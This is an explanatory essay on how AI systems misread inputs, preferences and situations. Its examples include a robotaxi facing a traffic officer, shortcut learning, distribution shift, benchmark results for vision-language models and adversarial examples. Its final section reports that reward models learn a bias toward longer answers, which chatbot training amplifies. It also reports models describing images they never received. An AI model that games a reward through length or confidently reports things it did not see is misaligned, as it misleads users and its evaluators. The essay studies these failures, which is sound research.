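# How machines misread signals, preferences and context, and how their errors compare with human errors

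## What does it mean to misread a signal, a preference or a context?

Machine learning is a way of building software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such software drives taxis, reads medical scans, answers questions and, increasingly, runs errands for people online. Many of the mistakes made by this software, and by people doing the same work, belong to one of three kinds. A misread signal is an error about what an input shows, such as taking a shadow for an obstacle. A misweighted preference is an error about how much a person cares about one thing relative to another. A misread context is an error about what situation one is in or what an instruction covers.

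"Misread" is a loose word for what a machine does. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a similar phrase, "cognitive errors", in a scheme for investigating accidents. It defines these as observable flaws in what a system does, without claiming that the system has a human-like mind. The same caution applies to all three terms above.

### One junction, three ways to fail

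A driverless car comes to a junction where a crash has closed one lane. The traffic light is red, but a police officer standing by the cones is waving vehicles past the closed lane one at a time. The car should creep past the officer despite the red light. The 1968 *Convention on Road Traffic*, an international treaty, requires road users to promptly obey officials who are directing traffic, and gives the officials' instructions precedence over lights, signs, road markings and the ordinary rules. A robotaxi could plausibly face this situation. Waymo (2024), which operates robotaxis, lists real-time response to first responders' hand signals among its cars' features.

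Suppose first that the sun is low behind the officer. The software that turns camera images into a list of objects detects a person standing by the road but misses the gesture, so the car stops at the red light and stays there. The car has misread a signal, and every later step of its processing uses incorrect information.

Now suppose the lighting is good. The software correctly registers the uniform and the waving arm but treats them as background and obeys the red light. The car stops and stays there, as before, so a bystander could not tell the two failures apart, but this time the software has misread the context. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Stopping Fails* that once an officer may overrule the signals, the rules in force change with the situation. Software built around fixed rules has to determine which rules apply before it can follow any of them.

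In a third version, the car goes because its software gives the officer's wave priority over the light, but it drives through the gap at forty kilometres an hour, an arm's length from the officer. The planning software scores possible paths on safety, comfort and time. The error here is a misweighted preference, because the software has no facts about the scene wrong but puts too much weight on arrival time, when the passenger would gladly have lost half a minute.

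A rough way to tell the three errors apart is to ask what information would have corrected the mistake. "That person is waving" would correct a misread signal, "the wave outranks the light" a misread context, and "she doesn't mind being a little late" a misread preference.

Human drivers can fail in all three ways too, because they are dazzled, unsure whether an officer overrides a traffic light, or in too much of a hurry. The classification applies to both people and machines, which is its main advantage for comparing them. The psychologist James Reason's better-known scheme for human error, which *OntoPret* (2025) summarises, sorts errors by the mental process behind them: slips of execution, lapses of memory, mistakes of planning or judgement, and deliberate violations. To apply it, an investigator has to know what the person intended, so it is difficult to use for a car.

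Engineers tend instead to sort errors by the stage at which they occur. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists the stages as sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, while Ezell and colleagues use observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Signal, context and preference correspond roughly to the first three stages. The last has no counterpart because a system can act wrongly without misreading anything, as when a car's steering drifts off a good planned path and the car clips a cone.

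### A case that is hard to classify

Suppose a traffic officer faces a car with one palm raised and waves the cross traffic through with the other arm. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) uses footage of an actor making gestures of this sort, which mean "stop" to the driver in front and "pass" to everyone else. The car's software might detect both arms but interpret the wave as a signal to this car, and the car would drive on.

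One can call that a misread signal, since the image shows the direction of the officer's gaze and the angle of the palms, and therefore whom the officer is addressing. One can equally call it a misread context, since the software identified every movement correctly and mistook only what the movements were for. Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, distinguish two layers, detecting that a hand went up and then judging whether the movement was deliberate and whom it was for. The same distinction applies to conversation between people. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, notes that a listener can hear the words correctly and still mistake what the speaker is doing with them, for example by taking a warning for a joke.

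*Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for classifying a robot's failure, which is to find the first error from which the robot never recovered and identify the smallest change that would have prevented it. If a sharper view of the officer's head and hands would have been enough, the car misread a signal. If the software already had that view but still attached the wave to the wrong vehicle, it misread the context. *Fine-MFA* (2026), which labels the failures of software agents, makes much the same distinction between a wrong value and a correct value attached to the wrong thing.

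Applying the rule requires access to the car's internal records, and even then *Embodied Turing Machines* describes its labels as judgements. Tandon and colleagues sorted eleven publicly reported incidents by whether perception, planning or control had failed, and gave seven of them two labels. The boundary between signal and context is therefore imprecise, which makes any count of errors by kind somewhat imprecise too. The distinction is still useful because the errors need different repairs. For example, a better camera would not help a car that already sees the officer clearly but obeys the traffic light.

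### How a system learns from examples

To train a model for junctions, engineers collect a large number of recorded scenes and pair each scene x with the right answer y, "go" or "wait". The model f is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it. A training program runs a scene through the formula, measures how far the output falls from the right answer (the "loss"), nudges the numbers so that the loss shrinks, and moves on to the next scene. Over many rounds this drives down the average loss on the n training examples:

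(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Engineers want a model to have a low average error over all the cases it will ever handle. Nobody can compute that average, so they use the average error on the training data instead, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains.

No one programs the car with a rule that a traffic officer overrides a light. If the trained car behaves that way, it is because doing so lowered the loss on the training examples, and those examples may not be enough to establish the rule. Bossen and colleagues mention a green light with a traffic controller waving cars forward at the same time. If every training scene with a waving officer looks like that, "go on green" and "go when the officer waves" produce the same loss, so training doesn't favour the second rule. The two rules conflict only when the light is red and the officer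 waves.

Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a video-game engine. The detector performed very well on further images from the engine but disastrously in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

### Distribution shift

The training average is a good stand-in only when the cases in use resemble those in training. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. Textbooks distinguish three forms, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies them to the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

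In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the right answer for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The officer's wave means the same at night as at noon, but the pixels differ. A blurred lens or a loose camera mount can cause the same kind of shift in daylight.

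Label shift occurs when the frequency of the outcomes, p(y), changes but what each outcome looks like, p(x|y), stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a disease that produces the same symptoms as before but is more common this year. On the road, a bicycle race might put an officer at every second junction. Each officer looks like those in the training scenes, but a model that learned to treat officers as very rare will be too slow to identify one.

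In concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x), changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drinks, which have different names in different regions of the United States. Bossen and colleagues observe that the meaning of a gesture also varies between countries. A car that learned gestures in one country may detect an officer's signal perfectly in another but respond to it wrongly.

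The form a change takes depends partly on what counts as the input. If a system's record of a junction contains only the colour of the light, the officer's arrival looks like concept shift, because the same red that used to mean "wait" now means "go". If the record also includes the officer, the inputs have changed but the relation between inputs and meanings has not. A system can therefore misread a context because its input left out the fact that determines the answer.

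Some forms are also easier to notice than others. Darkness is visible in the images themselves, so a monitor can detect it without knowing any correct answers. Dive into Deep Learning describes the opposite extreme, in which the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so that all cats become dogs. Nobody could detect that change without new correct answers.

Distribution shift does not account for every error. Hodge and colleagues contrast two traffic signs that a car designed for Europe might encounter. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car's makers planned for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the model may still fail on it if it appeared in only a few training images.

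### False positives and false negatives

The terms "false negative" and "false positive" make sense only relative to a stated question. If the question is "is an officer ordering this car to go?", a false negative is a miss, in which the officer gives the order and the software does not register it. A false positive is a false alarm, such as when a man on the kerb adjusts his hat and the software registers an order. For an obstacle detector, a false positive is a needless stop.

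At a red light, a miss leaves the car standing in the queue, whereas a false alarm sends it across a junction against the light. Software of this kind usually produces a probability that the order is real, and someone has to decide how high that probability must be before the car moves. If p is the probability, M the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm, going is the better choice when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which means p must be greater than F / (F + M). If a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss, the car should wait until the software is 99% sure. An ambulance stuck behind the car raises M, and if F is then only four times M, 80% is enough.

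Waiting can also cause harm. The usual fallback for a driverless car in doubt, the "minimal risk condition", is to slow down, pull over or stop. Tandon and colleagues object that this reduces the risk of a collision but ignores how a stationary car affects everyone else, including emergency crews. A car that never runs a red light by mistake may do so only because it stops far too often, so either error rate means little on its own.

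The share of a detector's alarms that are false also depends on how rare the real signal is. Suppose that somebody near the road moves an arm in 100,000 scenes, and that 100 of those scenes contain a real order. A detector that catches 99% of real orders and wrongly fires on 1% of the other scenes will report 99 real orders and 999 false ones, so about ten in eleven of its alarms are false. On the day of the bicycle race, when half the scenes contain real orders, 99% of the same detector's alarms are correct.

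### Bias and noise

Errors also differ in whether they repeat. Bias is the part of error that repeats in the same direction, and noise is the part that changes from one attempt, occasion or judge to the next. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, use the example of a bathroom scale. A scale that always shows four pounds too little is biased but not noisy, while one that shows two different weights when the same person steps on it twice is noisy. Similarly, a car that ignores every officer in a yellow raincoat is biased, while one that obeys an officer on one approach and ignores the same gesture from the same officer on the next is noisy. With people, noise also occurs between individuals, as when two drivers respond differently to the same officer.

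Averaging many attempts reduces noise but not bias. Measuring bias also requires knowing the right answer, while measuring noise does not. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate this in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with a shooting range where the viewer sees only the backs of the targets. The viewer can see how scattered the holes are, but can't tell whether a tight cluster is in the right place without seeing the bull's-eye. Bias is hardest to measure for preferences, because the right answer is in somebody else's head.

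### Worse, better or different

Comparing a machine's errors with a person's involves at least four questions: how often each goes wrong, on which cases, how consistently, and how detectably. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that machines are set apart by the kind of mistakes they make, not by how often they make them. People's mistakes, they write, cluster at the edges of what a person knows, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Hospitals that count surgical instruments and casinos that rotate their dealers rely on these patterns. By their account, language models' mistakes were spread across all kinds of topics and were stated with full confidence. That judgement was about the systems of early 2025, and each part of it can be tested by measurement.

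The four questions can have four different answers. Suppose human drivers and a robotaxi fleet both mishandle one in a thousand encounters with traffic officers, so their error rates are equal. The human errors may come mostly from tired drivers late at night, while the fleet's may all involve officers in yellow raincoats. When one human driver gets it wrong, the next will probably get it right, but every car in the fleet runs the same software and will repeat the error at that junction until an engineer corrects it. An unsure driver may also hesitate, wind down the window and ask, which alerts the officer to the problem, whereas a car that drives on at full confidence gives no such warning.

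## Why do models misread signals when conditions change?

Training lowers a model's average error on the examples its engineers supply but doesn't otherwise limit how the model reaches its answers. A model can therefore score well on familiar cases for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. It may rely on the wrong feature, the thing it detects may have become rarer since training, the camera may be dirty, or somebody may have altered the input to fool it.

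### Shortcuts

A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) might be trained to tell cows from camels. Half of its training photographs show cows, 95% of them on grass, and half show camels, 95% of them on sand. A model that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand is right on 95% of these images. On photographs where each animal is equally likely to stand on either surface, the background no longer indicates the animal, and the same model is right half the time, no better than random guessing.

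Training doesn't remove such a rule, because the grass rule and a proper cow detector produce the same loss for a cow on grass, just as "go on green" and "go when the officer waves" did at the junction. The odd 5% of images do produce a loss, which pushes the model towards features of the animal itself. But a large model can easily memorise those few photographs and keep the grass rule for everything else. Shape is also harder to learn than colour, since a cow's outline changes with every pose and angle. As with the detector trained on video-game roadsides, a test on more pictures from the same collection won't reveal the problem.

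Such a rule is usually called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. The cows are a real case. The software examined in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) found cows in Alpine pastures but missed or misidentified cows on a beach. The same paper used images from twenty camera traps, the automatic cameras that biologists use to monitor wildlife, and software that had learned the animals at some locations did poorly at new ones. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues retell an experiment in which rats, which have crude colour vision, seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour but turned out not to be using their eyes at all.

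Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. Their shortcuts are hard to spot because in most photographs a shortcut gives the same answer as the proper method. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) uses rendered scenes of simple solids in which the two disagree exactly half the time. One question is whether a pink cube would fit between a cylinder and a sphere. It would, because the cube measures 1.12 units on the ground and the gap 1.85. But the cube is nearer the camera, so in the picture it is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, which makes the cube look too big. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it wouldn't fit, but all three answered that it would when given a map of the same scene from above.

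Across 600 statements about which objects are closer, taller, touching, in between or able to fit, GPT-5.5 was right on 96% of those where the flat picture gave the right impression and 61% of those where it misled. The gap was 21 points for Opus 5.5 and 25 for Gemini. Part of the gap has other causes, because the misleading items for two of the five relations were also borderline or involved hidden objects. Without those two relations, the gap is 27 points for GPT-5.5, 12 for Opus 5.5 and 21 for Gemini. The models had no trouble with the relations themselves, scoring 99 to 100% when given the objects' coordinates and exact definitions. These runs used low reasoning effort, and more effort narrowed but did not close the gap on the "fits" questions.

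Dan also checked how often the flat-picture cue is right when a program scatters the objects at random. For four of the five relations, it was right on 82–99% of statements. Like the grass behind the cows, the cue is usually reliable, so relying on it would be sensible for ordinary photographs. Older experiments found that people also correct for distance only partly, and when Dan had the models draw each scene from above, Opus 5.5's maps corrected depth about as much as people do.

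Models can also use recognition of a familiar object as a shortcut. Nearly every rabbit has two ears, so a model can answer "how many ears?" by identifying the rabbit, without counting. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one with an altered count, such as a rabbit with four ears. The average accuracy of sixteen vision-language models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of their mistakes on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. People's accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. The comparison somewhat favours people, because each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, while each model answered alone with its reasoning mode off. Still, switching reasoning on in four of the models raised accuracy by only about 4 points.

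One of their checks points to the cause. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, presumably because the animal was harder to recognise. The models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with something removed, but for only 22–36% of those with something added.

An earlier study, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), found an even steeper fall in accuracy, from 100% on original images to 25% on altered ones, when it asked yes-or-no questions such as whether a five-legged puma has four legs. But models don't always rely on prior knowledge over what an image shows. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), they named the colour of "this" object correctly more than 80% of the time, even when the colour was wrong for that kind of object. Colour may be easier to read from an image than a count, which requires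 locating every part.

### A change in how common the signal is

A model can rely on exactly the right feature and still raise mostly false alarms when the real signal is rare, as the detector of officers' orders did. Take a medical test with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90% of people who have the disease, and 95% specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 95% of people who don't. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, 10,000 patients include 1,000 who are ill and 9,000 who are not. The test raises 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is

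900 / (900 + 450) = 67%.

Now use the same test to screen the general public, where 1% have the disease. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 9,900 are not. The test raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones:

90 / (90 + 495) = 15%.

The test is no worse at telling ill people from healthy ones in the screening programme than at the clinic. But a doctor who treated everyone who tested positive would be right two times in three at the clinic and less than one time in six in the screening programme.

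When a model outputs a probability, that probability depends partly on how common the outcome was in its training data. Suppose a model learned from the clinic's patients and gives a certain scan a 67% chance of showing the disease. The odds that a clinic patient is ill are 1 to 9 before the scan and 2 to 1 after it, so the scan multiplies the odds by 18. In the screening programme the odds start at 1 to 99, so the same scan raises them to 18 to 99, or a 15% chance, but the model will still report 67%.

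The correction takes one multiplication and no retraining, but it requires knowing how common the disease is in the new population. It also assumes that the disease looks the same in both populations. If screening picks up earlier and fainter cases, sensitivity will also fall and the corrected figure will be wrong.

### Blurred, blocked or unfamiliar input

Blur removes fine detail first and leaves outlines for longer, so a model that recognises cats mainly by their fur loses its evidence before a person does. A prominent finding of the late 2010s was that vision models of the time relied more on texture than on shape. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), this made them particularly sensitive to blur. The standard test, ImageNet-C (2019), added blur, noise, fog and similar damage to ordinary photographs, and models trained only on clean pictures did badly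 on it.

The weak points have since changed. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven open vision-language models on questions about pictures damaged in 49 ways. On a test of general picture questions, severe darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild "glass blur" that hardly bothers a human viewer lowered them by 8.1. Resampling or warping the picture lowered scores by up to 34 points. Turning it upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 kinds of damage did at their most severe. How bad a picture looks to a person is thus a poor guide to how badly a model will do on it, so engineers cannot easily judge by eye when a camera has become unsafe to use.

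Leading commercial models also tolerate some changes to an image much better than others. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) found that adding noise to scientific figures barely lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while rotating the figures lowered them by about 20 points. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could still find a target letter in a crowded display after the letters had been reduced to smears a few pixels wide. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of 170 diagrams exactly, and the same number after heavy blurring. Image compression lowered the count to 153, though a harsher setting lowered it only to 160.

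Such comparisons are difficult because nobody can list what a person has seen before. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how unfamiliar images are to people by how far people's accuracy falls below its level on clean images. On that scale, the models they examined were typically more accurate than people on clear pictures, but people were often more accurate under strong blur. These models were image classifiers and image-text matching systems, not the newest chatbots, so this finding doesn't contradict the good results above.

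A sensor can also fail completely. A person whose eyes are covered knows it, but a model that receives no image may answer as if it had one. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested models with questions about missing images. Asked to identify the celestial object "shown in this image", Gemini 3 Pro described Mars, including its southern ice cap, while GPT-4.1 answered Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon. Asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro answered ninety-eight. A model could report just as fluently on a dead camera feed unless separate software checks that the camera is working.

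### People and models on new distortions

Blur and compression no longer fairly test how models handle unfamiliar images, because pictures from the web are full of both. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur even in very large web collections. One replaces the picture with a mosaic of other photographs, another shifts strips of it sideways, like a broken video signal, and a third redraws it in bent vertical lines. The other three cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches of other pictures ("stickers"), or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion comes in five strengths, from nearly harmless to nearly impossible.

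Li and colleagues had 58 vision models sort the pictures into sixteen categories such as dog, boat and chair, and tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset. Nineteen students did the same task in a dark cabin, with 2.5 seconds to view each picture and two more seconds to answer, and earned a bonus for high scores. The best model got 67.5% right on average, GPT-4o 54.1% and the average person 47.0%. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, but they came from different people because each student saw only two of the six distortions.

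| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Shifted strips | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Brightness checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

People and the best models scored about the same on the first three distortions, and the models did far better on the last three. A few years earlier, people easily beat models on such tests. But the models may have scored well without recognising the objects. At full strength the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models classified the picture from the background that remained visible. Relying on background makes the cow classifier fail on a beach, but it helps when the cow is hidden and the grass is still visible. Judging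 by the low error consistency, the models also got different pictures wrong than people did. People might have done better with unlimited viewing time.

People did much better than models in several 2026 tests that used clear pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) set tasks that nobody can do at a glance, such as following a tangled rope from end to end. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Coding agents that wrote their own image-analysis programs solved between 24.7% and 50.6%. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people had all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, solving 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three attempts, but only 27.5% of those that involved counting. These scores exaggerate the gap,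 because the benchmark leaves out questions that models already answered reliably.

Models can also misread signals when conditions haven't changed. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of elementary skills, misperceived images account for 73% of the wrong answers. So when a model misreads a picture in use, an engineer can't assume that distribution shift caused the error. The model might have failed on a similar picture from its training data.

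### Inputs altered on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a model gets it wrong. The simplest way to understand how this is possible is to look at a linear classifier, which multiplies the brightness x of each pixel by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means "cow" and a negative score means "camel". Suppose the picture has 100,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. One photograph of a cow scores +2, which gives an 88% probability of "cow" under the standard formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

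Changing every pixel by 0.004, about one step on the 256-step scale that most image files use, has almost no effect if the changes are random. Some raise the score and others lower it, so they nearly cancel, and the typical total is 0.01 × 0.004 × √100,000, or about 0.013. But if every pixel with a positive weight gets darker by 0.004 and every pixel with a negative weight gets brighter by 0.004, all the changes lower the score. Each lowers it by only 0.00004, but 100,000 of them lower it by 4, from +2 to −2. The probability of "cow" then falls from 88% to 12%, although the photograph looks the same to a person.

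The total effect of random pixel changes on a linear model's score grows with the square root of the number of pixels, while the total effect of coordinated changes grows with the number itself, so the difference widens as pictures get larger. This difference also explains why a model can tolerate ordinary camera noise but fail on a coordinated alteration of the same size. Modern networks are not linear, but their scores respond roughly linearly to small changes around any one picture, so small changes can add up in them too.

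People also misread signals. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars lie across a pair of converging lines, like sleepers on a railway track, and the upper bar looks longer. Converging lines usually indicate distance, so the visual system corrects the bar's size for a distance that isn't there. The models in CueClash made the opposite mistake and failed to correct for a distance that was there. Both mistakes come from a rule that usually works. Disguises can fool people too. A man in a fake police uniform could wave a human driver through a red light as easily as he could a driverless car.

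A person looking at a picture that fools a network sees nothing wrong with it, so human supervision is little protection. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes networks as still "nowhere near as robust as human vision" after more than a decade of work, at least in the sense that the changes that fool networks don't fool people. That qualification matters because an attacker can calculate how to change each pixel to fool a network but has no such access to a human brain. People might prove more vulnerable if attackers had that access. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) takes a step in that direction by using networks to generate ambiguous images that shift what people perceive.

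There is little evidence that making models see more as people do also makes them harder to fool. Across a large set of vision models, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found only a weak correlation on average between human-likeness and resistance to adversarial attacks, although a few measures of human-likeness did predict robustness well. A model that resists such attacks also need not sort images the way people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states.

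### Does more training data solve the problem?

For damaged pictures, the effect of shift depends largely on what was in the model's training data. With enough varied data, most of the damage that used to be unfamiliar becomes familiar. Web-scale collections contain blurred and compressed pictures, and models trained on them do far better on the old corruption tests. When Li and colleagues trained one model further on some 336,000 pictures with the LAION-C distortions, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics.

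The same experiment also shows a weakness in the reply. Once a model has trained on a distortion, its score on that distortion no longer measures how well it would handle a new one. Training on one kind of oddity may help little with another. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), training two small models on drawings of animals with varying numbers of legs raised their accuracy on altered animals from zero to between 22% and 35%. The gains on other altered objects were smaller and inconsistent.

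Progress on unfamiliar subjects, as opposed to unfamiliar damage, has been uneven. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 image-text matching models from 2021 to 2025 on concepts far from the usual categories, including recent inventions, fictional things and culturally specific objects. On the harder pictures, the average recognition rate rose from 22.8% for the 2021 models to 48.4% for the 2022 models, fell to 41.1% for 2023, then rose to 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, recognition got worse for five of the seven groups of concepts. The team kept ordinary web-search errors when collecting the pictures and chose as harder those that an older model had matched poorly to their labels, so some of the apparent failures may be mislabelled pictures. The study also had no human score for comparison.

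The pattern also appears outside images. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that software for detecting AI-written text still lost accuracy on new kinds of text when it was trained on several pooled collections. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) kept the amount of training data fixed and varied its complexity. More complex data made the models better in some conditions but did not consistently improve them in unfamiliar ones.

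Adding more of the same data doesn't remove shortcuts. Another million photographs with 95% of the cows on grass would leave the grass rule as successful as before. A collection with as many cows on sand as on grass would help, because the grass rule would then be wrong half the time and training would favour the animal's shape. But somebody has to suspect the grass first, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that large models may still rely on backgrounds when the object is missing or unclear. Extra data doesn't solve the changed-frequency problem either, because a model can't match the clinic's 10% rate and the public's 1% rate at once unless something in the input shows which group a patient belongs to. Attackers can also wait until training is over and then look for whatever the finished model still gets wrong.

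## Why do models give the wrong weight to what people want?

The car that rushed past the police officer gave too much weight to arrival time. Engineers can set such a weight by hand when a system balances only safety, comfort and time, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer to any question a chatbot might receive. Chatbot developers therefore ask people to choose between answers, and use software to infer the weights from those choices.

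### Learning from choices

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same question and pick one. A training program uses many such choices to build a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a second training program adjusts the chatbot to write high-scoring answers more often.

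The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the same logistic function that turned the cow classifier's score into a probability. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%.

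Training infers scores from people's choices. The loss on each pair is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. If 73 people in 100 pick A, the average loss is lowest when A scores one point more than B. If 88 pick A, the best gap is two points. Training therefore gives more weight to things people choose more reliably.

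### One choice, many possible reasons

Options usually differ in many ways at once, and a choice doesn't show which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education. But Brown also comes before Penn State in the alphabet, and a standard Bradley-Terry model treats that as an equally plausible reason. More data of the same kind won't separate features that go together, just as more photos of cows on grass won't help a model separate the cow from the grass.

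Having few choices per person makes this worse. Wojtowicz and colleagues described each option with 4,096 numbers, but each participant made only 20 choices. To narrow the possibilities, they had a language model list reasons for choosing one option or the other and condense them into ten dimensions. These included privacy and respect for tradition for moral dilemmas, and emotional depth and humour for films. The preference model then had to find only ten weights per person.

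In the dilemma experiment, 450 people judged which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. In the film experiment, 449 people said which of two films they would rather watch. Among the participants who only made choices, about 150 in each experiment, the ten meaningful dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random ones did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. But random dimensions are a weak baseline. Ten dimensions chosen only because the options varied most along them did as well as the meaningful ones for films and slightly worse for dilemmas, so part of the gain may come from having a few informative dimensions, regardless of their meaning.

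The other participants could also correct the model's inferences, such as "likes emotional films". Confirming or deleting inferences improved predictions by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but didn't improve them for films. Adjusting inferences on a five-step scale added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. People preferred the corrected profiles even when the predictions got no better, so a user's approval of a profile is weak evidence that its weights are right.

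### How a slight tendency becomes a strong one

Length is the best-studied feature that models weight wrongly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three public datasets for training reward models and found that the longer answer was labelled better in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. The first figure comes from raters' choices, the second from upvotes on a technical forum, and the third from pairs in which a language model wrote one answer to be better and the other to be worse.

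The reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong one. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The models learned little from most pairs. When they became confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, including in most of the cases where they were confident but wrong. Length, like grass, is easy to detect and predicts the correct choice often enough to lower the loss.

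Training a chatbot on the scores exaggerates the tendency again. Suppose that raters see pairs of equally good answers, one of them 100 words longer, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The chatbot's training then maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting away from how the chatbot wrote before, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the ideal result, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by

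e^(score gap / β)

If the chatbot originally wrote the long and short answers equally often, then with β = 1 it writes the long one 60% of the time, which matches how often the raters preferred it. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, so it writes the long answer 98% of the time, even though the raters' preference was much weaker.

The chatbot can also write longer answers than any the raters compared. Suppose the score keeps rising by 0.4 for every extra 100 words, and a factual error lowers it by 2 points because 88% of raters reject the answer with the error when both answers are equally long. An answer with the error can then make up for it with 500 extra words. Real raters are unlikely to agree that the extra length makes up for the error. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, human annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the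 difference in length was moderate but the shorter one when it was very large.

Singhal and colleagues observed the exaggeration in practice. On the dataset with raters' choices, training increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained, versus 27% for the machine-written pairs and 53% for the forum. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they were to a target length. On the first dataset, the resulting chatbot beat the original in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as the one trained with the real reward model (58%). Language models judged these comparisons and may also be biased towards longer answers.

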